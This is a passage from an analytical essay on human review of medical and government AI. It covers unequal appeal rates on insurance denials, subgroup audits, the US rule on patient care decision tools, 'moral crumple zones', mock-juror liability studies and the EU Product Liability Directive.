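Income also affects who appeals. People who earn $25,000 a year are 9 percentage points less likely to appeal a denial than those who earn $100,000, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It*. One reason is a lack of information. *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers* (Gupta et al., 2024) found that more than half of low-income adults who had not challenged a bill didn't know that they could or whom to contact. Another reason is that insurers' helplines may be closed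 outside working hours (OR Manager, 2025).

A 2025 study of 51,299 denied claims by Horný's team found that low-income patients were also less likely to get a denial reversed (Shryock, 2025, *Low-income patients face uphill battle when fighting health insurance denials*). Patients from racial and ethnic minorities challenged fewer denials but won more often when they did, though they saved less money.

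That higher success rate does not necessarily mean that more wrong denials are corrected. Health Exec's *Patients making under $50K are less likely to have claim denials reversed* quotes the researchers' suggestion that some minority patients contested only denials that were "unequivocally wrong". The share of wrong denials corrected is the appeal rate times the success rate (a × s). A group that appeals 10% of its wrong denials and wins 70% of those appeals gets 7% corrected, while a group that appeals 25% and wins 50% gets 12.5% corrected.

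Other studies differ on race. *Rationing by Inconvenience* found that Black patients on Medicaid were less likely to win their appeals. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Prior Authorizations for Patients With Cancer* (2024) found no difference in prior authorization outcomes between Black or Hispanic patients and White patients. The three studies cover different kinds of insurance and different stages of the process, so all of them could be right. The evidence of a disadvantage is more consistent for income than for race.

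Education seems to matter less than one might expect. In Hoagland's study, the difference in denial rates by education disappeared after adjustment, and ScienceBlog reports that education was not correlated with success on appeal in the later study. Direct evidence on language is scarce. WHYY's *Most U.S. adults don’t know they can fight insurance denials* reports that Hispanic adults were less likely than Black or white adults to know they could challenge a bill or denial. Language may be part of the reason, but so may age or income.

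Patients in worse health are less likely to win an appeal, according to *Rationing by Inconvenience*, and they also have more to lose. The Scholars Strategy Network reports that about half of patients put off care or other spending after a denial, and that nearly half of those who put off care said their health got worse. The formula counts every uncorrected error as equally harmful, so it leaves out the greater harm to sicker patients.

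A patient's chances also depend on the clinic, since doctors' offices often file the challenge. *Variation in medical claim denials* reports that denials fall most heavily on safety-net providers, the hospitals and clinics that treat many poor and uninsured patients. It cites a study in which appealing cost about half of the denied revenue. A clinic with few billing staff may reasonably decide not to appeal, leaving its patients without anyone to file the challenge for them.

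### Where reviewers are scarce

The first layer of the safeguard is weakest where there are too few doctors. In *Who's really in the loop?*, a Viewpoint published in *The Lancet* in June 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human review of medical AI is often only symbolic. Pakenham-Walsh (2026), who coordinates a global health information network, quotes their conclusion that in low- and middle-income countries, oversight that assumes a human is always available is "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing".

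A review requirement could add risk. A clinician who sees 100 patients in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each. Spending one of those minutes checking the AI's output takes up more than a fifth of the day, and some patients may go home unseen. If the clinician approves everything without looking, nobody loses any time, but the health ministry believes the review is a safeguard and may see less need for others.

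One objection is that removing review moves the risk onto the same patients. Kulkarni and Visweswaran warn that models tested in well-funded academic hospitals may perform worse in rural or poor areas, so the error rate e is likely to be high there. If patients also have no practical way to appeal, review is their only protection. In the Kenyan clinics described earlier, clinicians filtered out about 42% of the AI's harmful recommendations. With an error rate of 10%, removing equally effective review would raise the rate of harm from 5.8% to 10%.

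Both arguments can be right, depending on what the clinician would do with the time and what care the patient would get otherwise. An unreviewed eye scan may be much better than no scan, while an unreviewed drug prescription may be worse than a day's wait. Abulibdeh and colleagues would keep humans involved. They want the AI's output to be one of several inputs to a clinical discussion, communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and institutions to bear more of the responsibility.

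A clinic that can't review every case properly could still carefully review a few kinds of decision, such as sending home a child with a high fever. It would then need some other check on the rest.

### Remedies that don't depend on a complaint

In the invented example, raising one of group B's figures to group A's standard would have these effects:

| Change in group B | Harm left in group B | Ratio to group A |
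|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 3.8 |
| Victims appeal as often | 4.2% | 3.0 |
| Reviewers catch as many errors | 3.5% | 2.5 |
| The AI makes as few errors | 2.6% | 1.9 |

Improving the AI helps most here, and a subgroup audit is the usual way to find out whether it needs improving. The hospital takes a sample of cases, establishes the right answer for each independently, and compares error rates by sex, age, ethnicity, income and so on. Kulkarni and Visweswaran recommend deciding in advance how large a gap will trigger recalibration. They describe a heart-rhythm model that its developers retrained with a fairness constraint. The gaps between groups shrank considerably, but performance fell modestly.

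Dambha-Miller and her co-authors want companies to publish results for each group before a hospital buys their software, and want hospitals to repeat the audits afterwards. The later audits should also record what happened after review, because a model's error rate doesn't measure whether doctors catch its errors equally often for every group.

Small groups are hard to audit. If the AI is wrong for 10% of a group and the hospital checks 50 patients from that group, there is an 11% chance of finding two errors or fewer. The hospital would then conclude that the AI works better for this group than for one with a true error rate of 5%. Hospitals that use the software in the same way could pool their cases.

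Under automatic re-review, one successful appeal can help everyone affected by the same fault. The insurer records why the first decision was wrong, then finds and reconsiders other decisions with that fault without waiting for anyone to ask. Suppose a fault affects 20 people in each group and, as in the figures above, each person has a 30% chance of a successful appeal in group A and a 12% chance in group B. The chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds is 99.9% in group A and 92% in group B (1 − 0.88²⁰), so the gap between the groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to about 8.

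This works less well for rare faults. If only three people share a fault, the chances are 66% and 32%. It also depends on the insurer recording the true cause, because nobody can search for similar cases if a file is marked only "approved on appeal".

Collective complaints can challenge a pattern that no individual could prove, but someone has to notice the pattern first. The Commonwealth Fund (2026) recommends more public reporting on denials and appeals. The figures would reveal such patterns only if insurers broke them down by income, race and language. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a community board with the power to suspend a system, and that board would need the same information.

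Funded advocates help people who would not manage an appeal alone. In KFF's *Survey of Consumer Experiences with Health Insurance*, nearly eight in ten respondents said they would probably use a public consumer assistance programme if they had a problem with their insurance. American law provides for such programmes, but they have lost federal funding. The Commonwealth Fund wants Congress to restore it.

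Advocates who wait for patients to call may still miss the people who need them most. *Nationwide Analysis of Legal Barriers to Cancer Care* found that, among people requesting legal help, Black callers had 34% lower odds than White callers of asking mainly about health insurance. Black callers may have had more urgent problems, so this doesn't prove that they were missing out on help with insurance. Relatives and health professionals were more likely than patients to call about insurance, which suggests that it helps to have someone else call. With the patient's consent, an insurer could automatically send every denial to the advocate's office, so that the advocate can contact the patient first.

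### The American rule on patient care tools

A US federal rule already addresses unequal errors. Section 92.210 of Title 45, reproduced in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), bars hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". The term covers anything that supports clinical decisions, from an AI model to a paper checklist. Since May 2025 these organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

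Section 92.210 survived a lawsuit against the wider regulation. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026), published on June 2, confirms that the other provisions, which include Section 92.210, "remain in force". The section was still in the federal code in mid-July.

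If the health department's civil rights office finds discrimination, the regulation also lets it require action for people other than the person who complained, including former patients and people who would have been patients without the discrimination. The regulation also affects appeals by requiring a qualified human translator to review any machine translation of a text that is critical to a patient's rights, which should include a denial letter.

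However, the duty to look for risky tools has a large gap. Kulkarni and Visweswaran note that AI can detect a patient's race, sex and age from the electrical trace of a heartbeat. A model that uses only this trace does not have race as an explicit input, so a hospital might decide that it has no duty to examine the model. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but someone would have to discover the problem. The section also does not expressly require hospitals to compare error rates between groups or publish the results.

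Income is not a protected characteristic either. An insurer whose appeals process works much better for rich patients than for poor ones does not break this rule unless the difference also amounts to discrimination based on a protected characteristic.

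## Who is accountable when a reviewed decision is wrong

A human reviewer is supposed to provide accountability, even if they catch few errors. Someone may be called accountable because they can explain a decision, because they can be punished or sued for it, or because they had the power to prevent the harm. One person may meet only some of these conditions.

Suppose a man arrives at a hospital at night with signs of a stroke. A clot-dissolving drug could save him, but it would be disastrous if he has a bleed in the brain. The hospital's software examines all 200 images from his brain scan, finds no bleed and sends ten of the images to the phone of an on-call radiologist, who can confirm or reject the result. The bleed appears only in images that the software left out, which the radiologist can't open in the app. The radiologist sees ten normal images and confirms the result. The man gets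 the drug and suffers permanent brain damage.

| | Can explain | Can face a penalty | Could have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Only why the ten images looked normal | Yes | Only by refusing to report |
| Hospital | Why it chose this app | Yes | Yes, by giving access to the full scan |
| Developer | How the software selects images | Yes, if a claim succeeds | Yes, by showing every image |

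The family can sue the radiologist, whose name is on the report. But nothing in the ten images gave the radiologist a reason to reject the result, and refusing all such reports would delay treatment for every stroke patient.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for positions like the radiologist's, where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, the operator takes the blame and this protects the technology's reputation. Companies may arrange this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident.

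One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, in which operators with misleading instruments shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Yet the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters that clogged, and its designers were responsible for the misleading instruments.

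Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that people focused on the operators' mistakes and overlooked the managers and designers who had set them up to fail.

The legal aftermath of the 2018 Uber crash was similar. Prosecutors charged the test driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 the driver, the only party to face criminal punishment, pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. Chiodo and colleagues write that Uber escaped all legal liability, but Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, notes that it settled with the victim's family.

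Some doctors expect to be blamed when they rely on an AI that turns out to be wrong, though we can't tell from famous accidents how often this happens in hospitals. In an interview study, *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one participant imagined a psychiatrist who trusted a machine's assessment of a patient who then died by suicide, and said, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault." Other participants disagreed about whether the doctor, the institution or the developer would be liable.

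### Green's argument against oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that human oversight can do harm long before an accident by making a bad system easier to adopt. Green examined 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people generally can't do the checking the policies require. Second, if everyone assumes the checking works anyway, an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and point to the official who makes the final decision. The agency and the vendor then escape responsibility, and frontline staff take the blame.

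Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, similarly criticize companies that advertise a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person does, and compare the practice to greenwashing. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have encouraged humanwashing because it excluded systems in which a human played a role.

The evidence on deference supports Green's first claim as a warning but not as a general rule. Michigan's fraud accusations were wrong less often when a person had reviewed them, and American social workers who saw a risk score seem to have protected children better. Where reviewers catch errors, an agency that relies on them isn't giving false reassurance.

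Even if both claims were true, they would not justify ending review. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 wrong decisions and reviewers catch 200 of them. Without the reviewers, the agency could no longer use them to avoid blame, but 200 more people would suffer a wrong decision. Green instead concludes that an agency should have to prove that review works before relying on it.

Green's alternative, institutional oversight, has two stages. First, the agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and support any planned human review with evidence. Second, the public must be able to examine that justification, and the agency can adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. For example, a health authority that wanted software to recommend hours of home care would have to show how many of the software's wrongly recommended cuts its officials catch in a trial.

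This evidence would fill a gap identified in a paper published by ECGI, a European corporate governance research institute. Most oversight rules assess the algorithm's predictions in isolation, even though a human makes the final decision. The experiments on doctors show that an accurate algorithm and a competent reviewer can still work badly together.

The proposal has several weaknesses:

- Delay can hurt people. If officials now make 2,000 wrong decisions a year and software with review would make 1,000, a year spent on approval means 1,000 extra errors. Lobel's complaint that lawmakers rarely hold existing human decisions to the same standard applies here.
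- Evidence goes out of date. Officials who do well in a three-month trial may become less careful after three years of mostly correct recommendations.
- Public approval doesn't establish that a system is safe or fair. A majority may happily approve software whose errors fall on a minority.
- Green wrote about government, and a private hospital or insurer has no obvious equivalent of democratic approval.

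A limited trial with a fixed end date would reduce the delay, and the agency could repeat the tests afterwards. The demand for evidence is sound despite the problems with public approval, and a hospital's board or a regulator could require that evidence without a public vote.

### Whether more involvement makes blame harder to assign

Giving the reviewer more power might fix the mismatch between blame and control, but Chiodo and colleagues argue that it also unavoidably makes the cause of a mistake harder to explain. A doctor's contribution is fairly easy to identify when the doctor makes one choice at the end. If the doctor and the software exchange many questions and answers, the doctor can do more good, but each answer changes what the software does next, and each new question changes how the doctor sees the case.

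They doubt that records would solve this. A log shows what the doctor entered and how the software responded, but not necessarily which entry affected the outcome.

Explaining what a system did can be much easier than predicting what it will do, but their argument treats the two as the same problem. A session with 20 yes-or-no questions can go more than a million ways, but investigators only need to explain the one recorded in the log. If the hospital has kept the exact version of the software and can reproduce its behaviour, they can rerun the session 20 times, changing a different answer each time. Testing every pair of answers would take another 190 runs.

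This method has limits. Changing an answer may lead the software to ask a new question, and nobody can know how the doctor would have answered it. If two mistakes were each enough to cause the harm, correcting either one alone wouldn't change the outcome. Even a perfect account of the causes wouldn't settle who was at fault, because a doctor can enter a wrong fact for an understandable reason.

Good records therefore weaken the trade-off but don't remove it. They are most useful if they also cover conditions such as how long the doctor had, which images were available and who set the workload.

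A clear record of who approved a decision can also be misleading. In the stroke case, the log would show one person pressing "confirm" at a precise time. That makes it easy to blame the radiologist, but an investigator would learn more by asking who decided to send only ten images.

### The clinician, the hospital and the developer

In the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). The dispute is usually over whether a reasonably careful doctor could have done the same. In the stroke case, a court might ask whether a careful radiologist would report a scan from ten images.

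A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and also for its own choices about equipment, staffing and training. Htin tests such choices with the Learned Hand formula, which American courts sometimes use to define negligence. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose that giving the radiologist the full scan costs $5 per patient, that the selected images hide a bleed in one patient in 10,000, and that a hidden bleed causes $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $100 per patient, so the hospital was negligent not to spend the $5.

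The radiologist had no such easy precaution. Htin makes a similar point about software that detects tumours from patterns no human can see. A doctor can't verify the result by looking, so the burden of checking is practically infinite. Under this formula the doctor is not negligent, though a jury may disagree.

The developer may be liable for careless design or for a defective product, though American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Most states also follow the "learned intermediary" rule, under which the maker of a drug or medical device can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. Having a doctor involved can therefore protect a developer against some claims, but not against a claim that the design was defective.

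### What mock jurors decide

Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to imagine being jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people read about radiologists who had missed an abnormality, in one case a brain bleed. The researchers varied what they told participants about AI.

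| What participants learned | Sided with the patient in the brain bleed case |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, with its rate of wrong all-clears | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants judged the radiologist more harshly if the AI had been right. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people expect AI to be almost magical and feel more sympathy for a radiologist once they learn that AI makes errors. Participants who learn that AI rarely misses a bleed may also conclude that this one was unusually hard to see.

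In a follow-up, 282 people judged a case in which the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist still missed the bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, with the AI's result already available. That fell to 53% when the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The second reading didn't help the patient, but it made the radiologist look more careful. Hospitals might adopt two readings for legal protection even if the second became a formality.

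Tacconelli and colleagues studied treatment rather than diagnosis. Their participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed by her chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision. The participants were 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The researchers included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts.

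This table groups the average ratings by the dose that the patient received:

| Dose given | Doctor's response to the AI | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed it | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected it | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Followed it | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected it | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

US adults rated doctors 0.42 points lower for rejecting the AI's advice, whichever dose the patient received. Doctors who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice scored slightly lower than those who followed its advice to give a nonstandard dose, but the difference was not statistically significant. German physicians penalised rejection most clearly when it led to a nonstandard dose.

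These results contradict an earlier worry that malpractice law would punish doctors for following unusual AI advice. They also suggest that rejecting the advice carries some legal risk, but the effects are modest. Every average reasonableness rating was above the midpoint of the scale, and these ratings don't establish what verdict a court would reach.

None of these experiments measured how participants would divide the blame among the doctor, the hospital and the developer. The results show that AI changes how people judge a doctor, but not whether a real jury would put more of the blame on an organisation.

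### How the law could encourage deference

Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology studies, thinks radiologists already risk too much by disagreeing with AI. According to Penn State, Baird warns that radiologists who are afraid to overrule a false alarm will order unnecessary tests, which make patients anxious and raise the cost of care.

A doctor may also make the opposite mistake and accept a wrong all-clear. Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time, and the doctor from the earlier worked example, who is right 80% of the time when working alone, reviews 1,000 of its answers. At the same rates of reliance as before, the doctor corrects 78 of the AI's 150 errors but adds 61 new ones, leaving 133 wrong answers.

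Now suppose every error harms a patient who sues, and patients win 75% of cases where the doctor overruled a correct AI and 50% where both were wrong, roughly as in the brain bleed experiment. The doctor harms 133 patients and loses about 82 cases. If the doctor always copied the AI, they would harm 150 patients but lose only 75 cases. Real patients seldom sue, and other kinds of error may bring different verdicts, but the example shows how a doctor's legal interests can conflict with patients' interests.

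Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that once a machine is demonstrably better at a diagnosis, malpractice law will treat its use as part of the standard of care. They predict that hospitals relying on doctors alone will then face negligence claims, and that a doctor who overrides the machine will be taking "a terrible malpractice risk" because the machine is more likely to be right.

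They worry that if doctors stop making independent diagnoses, hospitals will need fewer of them and train fewer replacements. In the resulting "diagnostic monoculture", as they call it, new medical records will mostly contain the machine's own diagnoses and the results of treatments based on them. If the machine consistently misreads some set of symptoms, there may be no data that would reveal the mistake.

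They propose changing the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a doctor. They admit this would be expensive, because hospitals would pay for both the machine and the doctor. It could also harm individual patients if the doctor overrules too many correct diagnoses. The blind checks on a random sample of cases, described earlier, would be a cheaper way to keep independent evidence.

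It is unclear whether legal risk has already made doctors more deferential to AI. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a systematic review, found that most physicians expect to rely on their own or a colleague's judgement if they disagree with AI, but they may act differently when a lawsuit is possible. The review also found only three studies that explored malpractice and four that explored liability.

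### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU is about to make it easier to claim against developers. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A patient must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but need not prove that the developer was careless.

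In the Council of the European Union's text of the directive, several recitals, which explain its purpose, limit a developer's ability to blame the user. Under these recitals, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes foreseeable misuse, such as a lapse of concentration by someone operating machinery. A patient could argue that a doctor's deference to medical software is just as foreseeable, and that an on-screen reminder about automation bias is no defence. Courts would still have to accept the comparison between a machine operator and a doctor.

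Under Article 13, a developer's liability to the patient is not reduced when someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. The family in the stroke case could therefore claim full compensation from the developer of a defective app even if the radiologist was also careless. The developer might then try to recover part of the money from the hospital.

The directive also addresses the problem that the developer holds most of the evidence. If the patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant material and, where necessary, to present it in an understandable form. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them.

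A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, including any legal requirement to log its operation;
- it obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use.

Another presumption can apply when complex technology makes the link between the AI and the harm too difficult to prove. Article 10 also requires the patient to show that a defect, or the link to the injury, is likely, although Htin describes the presumption as automatic. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

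The presumption about missing logs gives developers a strong reason to keep records, but only where another law requires logging. The AI Act's logging duty for high-risk medical software doesn't begin until August 2028, so until then a patient would need to rely on a different logging requirement.

Products already on the market stay under the older rules, but if an update or continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, it counts as a new product from that moment. A hospital that substantially modifies a system without the developer's involvement could become liable as a manufacturer.

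The directive mainly covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, not financial loss or discrimination alone. A farmer who loses a subsidy over a misread satellite image would have to seek compensation another way, as would a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay, unless the refusal leads to an injury. The directive also does little about a hospital that uses sound software badly, for example by giving radiologists too little time. National negligence law still governs such cases.

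### Moving liability towards organisations

Several proposals would put more of the legal risk on those who can change the system. Chiodo and colleagues would hold individual reviewers solely liable only if they had acted maliciously or with serious negligence. For cases where nobody can identify the cause, they suggest learning from British asbestos law. In 2006 the House of Lords ruled on the cases of workers who had developed a fatal cancer after exposure to asbestos at several employers. Nobody could prove which exposure had caused the disease, so the court made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. An employer responsible for 30% of the exposure would pay 30% of the damages.

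Splitting damages would stop a hospital and a developer from escaping liability by blaming each other. But while courts can divide damages by years of exposure, they have no equivalent measure for dividing a misdiagnosis between software and a radiologist. The victim also receives less than the full amount if one defendant can't pay. Parliament changed the rule for this cancer within months, so that a victim could recover the full amount from any responsible employer. That rule would be better for injured patients, and the hospital and the developer would settle their shares between themselves.

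Htin would keep negligence as the main test but define what organisations must do. Deployers such as hospitals would have to design the reviewer's work around human abilities and train staff with examples of the AI failing. Developers would have to show that they had followed a recognised safety standard. If they could not, a court would presume negligence after an unexplained harm. Deployers and developers would both monitor the system in use and report serious failures to a shared database.

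Htin prefers this to strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Htin argues that strict liability would discourage innovation and suits AI badly because models change after release. The EU directive partly addresses the second objection by holding manufacturers responsible for changes they control. Strict liability also helps patients, because they don't have to prove what a reasonable developer would have done.

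The weakness of Htin's plan is that following a standard would count as evidence of reasonable care. A developer could complete the paperwork for software whose errors reviewers rarely catch, much as a hospital can present an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Courts could instead give weight to measured results, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers caught and what the hospital did when that share was low. This would reward hospitals for testing their reviewers, whereas under the GDPR a bad result can be used as evidence against them.

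Moving liability to organisations could make individual doctors less careful, though a doctor who ignored an obvious bleed would still face a negligence claim and professional discipline. The radiologist with ten images had no such warning and could not have seen the other 190, even under threat of a lawsuit. If the hospital or the developer had faced that threat, one of them might have fixed the app.
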